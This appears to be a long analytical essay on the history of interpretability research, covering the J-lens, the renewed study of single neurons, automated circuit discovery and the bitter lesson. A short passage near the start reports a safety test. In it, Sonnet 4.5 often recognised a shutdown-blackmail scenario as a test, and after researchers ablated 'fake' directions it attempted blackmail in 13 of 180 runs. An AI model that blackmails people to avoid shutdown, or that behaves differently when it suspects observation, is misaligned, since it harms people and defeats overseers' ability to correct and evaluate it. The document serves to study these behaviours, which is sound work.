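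Some tasks do not depend on it. Asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic.

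The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, agree that there are close parallels, discuss their limits and propose further tests. They had corresponded with Anthropic during the work, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it said that the situation looked like a test. After researchers removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it said this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

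The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. In a broader test across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials and worked poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, so a reading with no sign of misbehaviour doesn't show that a model is safe.

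### A different standard of success

Compute explains less of this progress than the size of the models might suggest. One backward pass through a network gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer. For the largest GPT-2, whose residual stream has 1,600 entries, 1,000 prompts would therefore take about 1.6 million passes, far less compute than training a modern model. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the logit lens, available since 2020, captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. In 2020, nobody had a model that did this much reasoning without writing it out, or a reason to look for a workspace.

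VPD likewise depends more on a stricter definition of "unnecessary" than on hardware, at least until someone applies it to a large model. The sparse transformers are the exception, because they use a lot of compute. But methods for training sparse networks already existed, and the inefficiency became worthwhile only when researchers had a new purpose for them.

Researchers also changed how they judged success. They now care more about whether changing a representation changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way than about reconstruction error, the measure they had applied to SAEs. The J-lens counts as an advance by the new standard but would fail badly by the old one, because the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The new standard is a better test of an explanation, but it is also easier to pass with a partial one. Since each group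 designed its own tests, nobody can yet say which of these methods explains the most.

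## The return to single neurons, late 2026

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders usually assume that a model's own neurons are too tangled to study one at a time. Nick Cammarata helped establish that assumption as a co-author of *Zoom In*. In October 2026, by then a researcher at Goodfire, he withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words. Cammarata now thinks that the field misread its best-known evidence and that people can understand most neurons in modern models without first decomposing them. He calls this a working hypothesis.

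### The image-model evidence, reread

Cammarata rejects both famous examples from the image classifier InceptionV1. The first is the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now says it detects a V shape found in both. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues looked for a shared visual property and found none. The new reading should be easy to test by giving the network images of V shapes without a cat or a car. It would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

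The other example is the circuit in which a car signal spreads across neurons that mainly detect parts of dogs. In 2020, the researchers thought the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later layers could retrieve it. If so, some later neuron should read that combination, but Cammarata says none does. He and Chris Olah found the circuit in 2019. It was the only one they published, and he has never seen another or heard of one from anyone else, so there is very little evidence for a claim about how networks in general store information.

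Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural changes that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained one. His explanation is that flaws in the old architecture made the later layers "overflow", and weak interpretability tools made the result look worse than it was.

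He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He reports that the smallest had broader neurons, such as one car neuron that covered many kinds of car. In larger versions, that neuron split into several for specific kinds. If networks mix unrelated features when they run out of room, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing, but he did not find this.

The retraining is the best evidence in the essay because it changes the suspected cause and holds the obvious alternatives fixed. It suggests that a shortage of neurons did not make InceptionV1's last layer unreadable. But "easily interpretable" is a matter of judgment, and the large study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found newer image classifiers no easier to interpret than an old one. The two results may be compatible, since Cammarata's comparison is about one particularly bad layer. Zimmermann's test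 would be a good check because it relies on people with no stake in the answer.

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also provides contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet predates the improvements he credits, but then his claim would cover only networks with a suitable architecture.

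### Recursive generalization

Some neurons in modern models still respond to a strange mixture of inputs. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new inputs during training, each a small extension of what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training would find that "iy" and "do it yourself" had nothing in common, and might well call the neuron polysemantic.

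Recursive generalization and superposition give different reasons why things share a neuron. Under superposition, unrelated features can share one because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. Under recursive generalization, features share one because they are related, though perhaps only through intermediate steps. The basic toy models of 2022 could not have distinguished between these explanations. Their features were independent random numbers, so no two were more closely related than any other two, and the networks had nothing to generalize over.

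The idea's weakness is that a chain of plausible steps can connect almost any two concepts, especially for someone who already knows both ends. Cammarata addresses this by watching neurons during training. He retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, and they began responding to related inputs in ways that made sense to him. A stricter test would show raters both real chains and chains invented for random pairs of inputs, without telling them which were which.

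Cammarata traces the idea to a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on, written before he had watched neurons grow over training.

### Counting readable neurons in language models

In 2023, interpreting individual neurons in language models looked nearly hopeless. The median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

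His new estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It counts "neuron poles" instead of neurons, because neurons in most recent language models can have large activations of either sign. In these models, a neuron computes its activation a from two vectors of weights, g and u:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the vector that the MLP block receives, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) acts as a gate. If g · h is 3 and u · h is −2, the activation a is about −5.7. If g · h is −3 and u · h is still −2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is about 0.3. The neuron adds the product of a and a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. The two signs can have different functions, and each counts as a pole.

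In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

These percentages depend on how Cammarata counts, as he acknowledges. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes its role look less coherent. Imperfect tools also affect the figures. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", a connection the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

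These choices must explain some of the contrast with 2023. Adam Jermyn's ratings for *Towards Monosemanticity* deliberately included weak activations, while Cammarata gives more weight to strong ones. His weighting is reasonable if the model mostly relies on strong activations, which his colleagues tested next.

### The companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a Goodfire paper that Cammarata co-wrote, studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

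They first tested how many neurons the model needs. At every token, they set the most weakly activated 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. This supports the focus on strong activations, since most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from its highest 3% and lowest 3% of activations.

Whether 2.9% is small depends on the measure, as it did for SAEs. It would raise a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06. In the earlier made-up example for GPT-4's dictionary, where ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.18, that increase would be equivalent to training the model with about half the compute. Using an SAE in a single layer of GPT-4 raised the loss much more, but the SAE described the layer with a few dozen features, while the neuron method keeps hundreds of exact activations per layer.

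Tigges and colleagues then examined what each neuron does by tracing, for a given activation, which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones used the result. They grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron mainly for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Grouping by function changes what counts as polysemantic. A neuron that responds to two unlike inputs has one mode if the model uses it the same way in both cases. This seems a sensible way to study computation, but it means the result doesn't directly contradict earlier findings about the variety of inputs that activate a neuron. The paper also says that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

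Research agents wrote the descriptions. They ran experiments on each neuron and summarised what they found, and the team tested the summaries in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second AI model read the description and judged whether the neuron would activate somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. The team switched the neuron off, put the predicted activations in its place, and recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to recover.
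- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the least impressive of the three because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong. An auditor searching for rare behaviour would need a much more precise description.

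The simulation test sets a higher standard for a description. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that is recoverable, a score of 73% means that the simulated activations recovered about 0.006. The test is close to the kind that Leo Gao had proposed in defence of full reverse engineering. However, the 73% is for replacing one neuron. A complete account of the model would have to remain accurate when researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once, and small errors could then add up.

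The synthetic passages are good evidence that many descriptions identify something the neurons actually respond to. A description that only listed accidental features of the texts that most strongly activate a neuron would be a poor guide to writing a text that activates it even more.

### What a neuron adds to the model

The research organisation Transluce went back to neurons before Goodfire did, in a study released in November 2025 and later revised as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Arora and Wu had also led *AxBench*, the benchmark on which SAEs did so badly. In the new study, they and their colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and they used this to trace circuits made of neurons.

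Their method relies on gradients. The simplest such method multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If the activation is 4 and each unit of activation adds about 0.5 to a logit, switching off the neuron should lower the logit by about 2. A program can therefore score every neuron without switching each one off in turn. The method also needs no dictionary, which avoids the compute needed to train one and the error it introduces.

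The strongest support from outside Goodfire came on 23 November 2026, when two Anthropic researchers, Jasmine Shone (then in the company's fellowship programme) and Lisa Dunlap, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it, using the J-lens to find which words the neuron's output makes the model more likely to produce.

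For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description based on the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron adds the word only when its activation is negative, so someone who read its output vector but ignored the sign would also be misled.

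Shone and Dunlap used this approach to revisit three objections to studying neurons:

- **Neurons respond to unrelated inputs.** In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.
- **Representations change between layers.** When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** It usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

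The 1% figure describes what neurons add, not what they respond to. The other 99% may still include neurons that respond to several kinds of input, as the "John" neuron responds to at least two. The figure also depends on the J-lens, which might miss a second contribution that doesn't fit in a single token. Still, the rest of the model can use only what a neuron adds, so for someone tracing a computation, two concepts mixed in the output would be a worse problem than variety in the inputs.

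Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks, as others had done with SAEs. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readings. Without labelled examples, the chosen neurons were mostly better than keyword and similarity searches at detecting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labels tended to do better than the neurons. The chosen neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

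The neurons were also useful for finding things nobody had labelled, which defenders of SAEs had claimed was the main advantage of dictionaries. They helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead.

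### Objections

The first critics were responding only to the essay. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Christopher Potts called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

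The companion paper partly answers Potts, who has defended interpretability against other sceptics. Descriptions that can be used to predict and simulate neurons are harder to dismiss as hunches, even if the tests are imperfect. Hilton's objection is more serious. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron does is very different from knowing how a million of them together produce a program or a decision to deceive someone. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and has said that some readers took his claims too far.

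In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep at each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase in the Goodfire paper. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The same happened, to different degrees, in all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron for every token.

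| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

This shows how much would be left to explain even if most neurons were interpretable. If 3% of neurons couldn't be explained, which is in the middle of Cammarata's range, the largest Gemma 3 model would still use more than 8,000 unexplained neurons at every token, and no person could follow the other 277,000 either. The study doesn't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret. It hadn't yet tested the 90% claim, and in every model family the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model.

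The same study found that the headline figure of 92.2% overstates the share of active neurons that Tigges and colleagues removed from the model Goodfire tested. They left intact the model's shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router chooses. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai could cut this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

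The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons receive only a narrow range of inputs. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

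Another concern is that the results may hold only for familiar text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Such tests matter for safety because a description that works on ordinary web pages could fail on the strange input that triggers bad behaviour. The post also proposes that an explanation should help us predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt does.

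### Where superposition might still be

Clean neurons would not refute superposition in general. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained transformers use something like it in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, mainly because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that VPD, which was not constrained by neuron boundaries, found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

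The difference in need is clear in the largest GPT-2. It has 307,200 MLP neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 of those vectors can be at right angles to each other, so with 192 neurons per dimension, a lot of overlap is unavoidable. Inside an MLP block, by contrast, each neuron has its own coordinate.

This overlap could make circuits hard to read even if every neuron were clear. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that two components may appear strongly connected just because their vectors overlap in the stream, although the model never uses them together. Anthropic published the paper in August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay. Turner, Wu and Batson still treated neurons as polysemantic, but their point about connections doesn't depend on that, since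 they write that interference would remain even with a perfect set of features.

If Linsefors is right, much of the past work on SAEs still had a sound motive. For example, Anthropic trained its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, which has no neurons to use instead. The clearest mistake would have been training dictionaries on MLP activations without first checking whether the neurons were good enough.

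### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so it gains if people believe models are easy to understand. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards.

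The supporting studies aren't fully independent either. Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap did their work, has invested in Goodfire, and Transluce is another of OpenAI's four assessors. These ties don't make the results wrong, and much of the evidence comes from open models that anyone can examine, as inneratom-ai did. But they are a good reason for people outside the company to test the 90% figure, especially since Cammarata and his colleagues made most of the judgments about what counts as one job.

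### A mistaken idea corrected, or a new idea?

One reading of the episode is that a celebrated idea misled the field. Researchers generalised from one neuron and one circuit, and the resulting theory was so appealing that many stopped looking at neurons. They then used a great deal of compute on dictionaries such as Gemma Scope. Agents can now inspect thousands of neurons without any particular theory of how networks store features, and many of the neurons turn out to be readable. On this reading, the field would have been better off without the idea, and researchers are now using compute, in the form of many agents, to correct the mistake.

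The claim that the field stopped looking at neurons is too strong, since Tigges and colleagues cite work on them from almost every year since 2021. This account also omits that large-scale inspection had already failed once, in OpenAI's 2023 project, and that the results helped convince people that neurons were a dead end.

The other reading is that the correction depended on new ideas. Shone and Dunlap asked what a neuron adds to the stream. No amount of compute spent describing the text that activates the "John" neuron would have answered that question, but the logit lens would have given a rough answer in 2020. Retraining InceptionV1 took little compute even by 2020 standards. Nobody seems to have done it with this question in mind, probably because superposition already offered a satisfying explanation for the mess.

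Compute deserves more of the credit for the neuron descriptions. In 2023, GPT-4 read examples and wrote a summary, while the agents of 2026 can form a guess about a neuron, test it and revise it. They can also work towards scores that don't require a person to judge every case, such as how strongly a new passage activates the neuron. Automated search comes closer to doing the work on its own here than in any earlier episode, although people chose the scores and decided to look at neurons again.

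The models under study, the AI that describes their neurons, and the standard for calling a neuron readable all changed between 2023 and 2026. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, but doing so would be fairly easy. Researchers could have 2026 agents describe GPT-2's neurons and run the 2023 method on Qwen, scoring both by the same standard. If GPT-2's neurons also turn out to be readable, the 2023 tools were inadequate and the field gave up on neurons too early. If not, newer models have more readable neurons, and the pessimists of 2023 may have been right about the models they had.

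## The bitter-lesson reading of this history

In a reading of this history based on Sutton's essay, optimisation took over, step by step, work that had depended on human judgement. Researchers first traced circuits by hand, then trained dictionaries to find the parts of circuits, and finally trained models and agents to write the explanations, including research agents that describe neurons. The clearest example is a circuit that researchers traced by hand in 2022 and have since used to test automated methods.

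### Tracing a circuit by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model prefers it to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. A simple rule is enough to find the answer: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

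To see how the model does this, they worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they replaced one head's output on the original with its output on the copy, but only along the direct routes from that head to the component they were studying. If this greatly reduced the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", the component depended on that head's output.

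They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first one and record its position. A pair of induction heads helps with this.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

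A person decided where to look next, guessed what each head did and designed an experiment to check the guess.

When Wang and colleagues replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both about equally if the circuit is complete. The circuit passed this test when they chose the heads at random or removed a whole class, but failed when a simple search picked heads one by one to maximize the gap between the two results. The gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's normal logit difference of 3.56. Even here, a simple search exposed a flaw that the researchers' own choices of heads had missed.

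### Automating the search

Five months later, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided this kind of research into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, choose the units to study, and then patch activations until only the necessary connections remain. Their program, ACDC, automates the patching:

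1. Start at the output and consider each connection leading into it.
2. Replace what flows along that connection with what flowed there on a comparison sentence.
3. Measure how far the predictions move from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.
4. Delete the connection if the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, then repeat the process for earlier components.

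On the indirect-object task, one run took eight minutes on a single data-centre graphics card. It returned nine heads, all from the hand-traced circuit, and they were enough to do the task. The run missed the heads that push against the right answer. A lower threshold recovered these, along with many that Wang and colleagues had not documented. Some of the extra heads may be errors, but others may be real, because the hand-traced circuit isn't a fully reliable standard, as Conmy and colleagues point out.

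ACDC reruns the model for each connection it tests, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used gradients to estimate the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates can be rough, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an R² of about 0.27 between estimated and measured effects on one task. But the method ranks connections well enough to recover known circuits better than ACDC on average.

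Edge pruning turned the search for circuits into a training problem. It gives every connection an adjustable mask and optimizes all the masks together by gradient descent to choose which connections to keep. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that this scales to a model with 13 billion parameters, while attribution patching can miss important interactions between components. In GPT-2, edge pruning found equally faithful circuits with less than half as many connections as those found by the earlier methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places attribution graphs, which are built from dictionary features, in the same line of work.

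This part of the history fits Sutton's pattern very well, but faster searches did not quickly produce many interesting circuits. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, written around the end of 2024, still considered the 2022 circuit the most interesting one in any language model and called the field "conceptually bottlenecked". In September 2026, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* was still testing automated methods on the task from the 2022 work.

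The results also depend on which sentences researchers give the search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits that attribution patching had found in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A circuit found on sentences that mention two people scored 0.62 on such sentences but 0.25 on sentences that mention three. A supporter of the bitter lesson could reply that researchers should automate the choice of sentences too.

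### From finding parts to explaining them

A list of heads doesn't explain what each one does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had a research agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 work out the role of each component in six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed explanations, ran experiments and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls on average. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, but overall it did no better than the same model answering in one go from a fixed set of results.

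Agreement with published work turned out to be a poor measure of success. Claude could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their functions from memory, though it also used the experimental results, since its performance fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled them. Some published labels were also doubtful. One supposed previous-token head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases across 150 ordinary texts.

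Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a score that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Groupings that scored better on this test tended to agree more with the experts' groupings, though not for every circuit.

Agents have done better on other kinds of components. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had agents test competing explanations of features and neurons, which produced better explanations than one-shot descriptions.

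*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes replacing hand-designed agents with a trained assistant. Researchers would choose a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention, and train the assistant on large amounts of data. They would also constrain the assistant so that what it learns is in a form people can read. In the essay's example, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder given only this list answers questions about the model's behaviour. The essay calls this approach the one "most aligned with the bitter lesson".

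| Method | What people chose | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Hand tracing | Task, units, experiments, explanations | Measured the effects of patches |
| ACDC | Task, sentences, units, threshold | Selected connections one at a time |
| Edge pruning | Task, sentences, units, target size | Selected all connections together |
| Research agent | Task, circuit, available tools | Designed experiments and wrote explanations |
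| Concept decoder | Prediction task, form of the concept list | Learned the concepts and how to use them |

Computers clearly took on a larger share of the work, but the wider history is less uniform than the table shows. In the 2025 tests, linear probes and simple prompts beat dictionaries that took far more compute to train. Researchers then returned to neurons, which removed the need for a dictionary.

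### Three claims with one name

People invoke the bitter lesson for at least three claims about interpretability:

- Interpretability won't improve models, because scaling will.
- Interpretability methods that encode human assumptions about networks will lose to more general methods.
- It is better to build a general problem-solver than to study networks directly.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, trained explainers could be the best way to understand networks even if that understanding never made a model more capable.

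### Whether interpretability improves models

Potts argues that proposals based on interpretability don't have to be the specialised, knowledge-heavy kind that Sutton warns against. The main example is positional encoding, which tells a transformer where each token is in the sequence.

Attention scores by themselves compare the contents of two positions without regard to order. BERT and GPT-2 account for order by adding a learned vector for each absolute position. GPT-2 has 1,024 such vectors, so it has none for the 1,025th token. Training the same design on longer texts adds more vectors, but the model has to learn each one separately.

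A common alternative rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If each position adds 10 degrees, a query at position 105 and a key at position 100 differ in rotation by 50 degrees, as do a query at 5,005 and a key at 5,000. The score depends on the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, so what the model learns about nearby words applies anywhere in a text. Models still need some adjustment to work well on texts much longer than those they were trained on.

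According to Potts, scaling up absolute encodings would not have been enough, and better schemes helped make today's long context windows possible. This is a good counterexample to the idea that insight and scaling compete. It is weaker evidence for the value of mechanistic interpretability, because Potts describes the research as "guided by interpretability in a broad sense". Researchers studied where models failed and what their representations looked like, which is much less than reverse engineering them.

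Potts also acknowledges a case where interpretability did not contribute. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuit analysis to find the cause.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a more direct use, which is to break each training update into interpretable parts and keep only the useful ones. For example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang learns both the mathematics and the slang. Removing the "pirate" direction from the update fails because the model learns the slang another way, so the method has to work with the training process.

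Goodfire says this method fits the bitter lesson because it adds computation to training and doesn't write human rules into the network. That seems a fair description of the aim. But the company is promoting its own work, and it acknowledges in the essay that simpler methods might solve the pirate example. A better test would compare this method with ordinary training using the same total compute, including the compute used by the interpretability tools.

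### Whether methods with built-in assumptions lose

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, closely parallels Sutton's remark that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. They argue that complex systems resist reduction to simple mechanisms. For instance, meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

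They also argue that compressing a model into an explanation a person can hold in mind means leaving out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. The weights of an advanced model can take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, much of the model would seem to be unnecessary.

This argument works well against a short explanation of a whole model, but it is less convincing for a single behaviour. Wang and colleagues used the indirect-object circuit to predict a weakness in the model. They reasoned that if the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. With a sentence about John instead, it was 0.4%. They concede that someone could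 have found this weakness without the circuit.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. This may be more practical, but it also relies on human assumptions, since researchers choose which concepts to look for.

Rogers argues that the supposedly general methods behind language models also contain a lot of human knowledge. Choosing training data to suit particular benchmarks, in Rogers's view, is like the older practice of writing rules by hand, except that developers now supply hundreds of examples of each pattern. Training on text generated by another model still relies on human knowledge, because that model learned from people too.

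The same is true of AI systems that explain networks. Claude had already learned about the published circuit before Haklay and colleagues ran their experiments. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to describe their own internals, using the results of existing interpretability techniques as the correct answers. Such an explainer may be faster and more flexible than the techniques used to train it, but it can learn their mistakes.

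Some built-in knowledge is worth keeping. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which approximates space and time with a grid of points. Cranmer says some of its problems are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the known symmetries. Without those symmetries, the network seems to need far more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende adds that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically.

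In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building into their systems. Yet he accepts convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Rotary positional encodings make a similar assumption about text.

Rezende's distinction is useful for interpretability because some of the field's assumptions are much better founded than others. A transformer's layers add to a shared stream. This is an exact fact about its design, and ACDC relies on it when it draws connections between layers that aren't adjacent. The idea that a network's concepts are sparse directions with clear meanings is a guess, and the dictionaries whose usefulness disappointed researchers were built on it. The bitter lesson should therefore make people wary of this guess about concepts, but it gives them little reason to ignore what they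 know about a transformer's design.

### Whether to build a general problem-solver first

Sutton writes that we want "agents that can discover like we can", which suggests leaving interpretability to a sufficiently capable general system. Analysing models by hand takes more human labour as they grow. A general system would improve with compute, and people could apply it to each new model without starting again.

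Nielsen's counterexample is factoring whole numbers, where human understanding of algorithms had contributed far more progress than faster hardware. This is a good argument against relying on hardware alone, but it doesn't rule out a general problem-solver, which might discover the algorithms itself.

The more serious difficulty is that explanations have no check as simple as multiplying the factors to verify a factorisation. A problem-solver asked to match published explanations might recite them, as Claude could have done, or reproduce their errors. It would also be a network that people don't understand, so they would need an independent way to test its explanations. Waiting also has a drawback, since people are already using models whose workings they can't explain.

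### Who chooses the objective

The main objection to the bitter-lesson reading is that every method that scaled optimised an objective someone had to think of. Dictionaries reconstruct activations from a few features, ACDC removes connections while preserving a model's predictions, and a concept decoder predicts behaviour from a short list of concepts.

This rejoinder is true, but in its simple form it restates Sutton's lesson. He credits search and learning and calls for "meta-methods" that can find complex solutions, and turning circuit discovery into a training problem is the kind of idea he favours.

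However, if every idea that makes compute useful counts as evidence for the bitter lesson, no history could count against it. The lesson makes a real prediction only if it distinguishes between ideas. Ideas that define success but leave the form of the solution open should outlast those that prescribe the form. On this reading, an objective such as predicting a model's behaviour should do better in the long run than one that assumes sparse directions.

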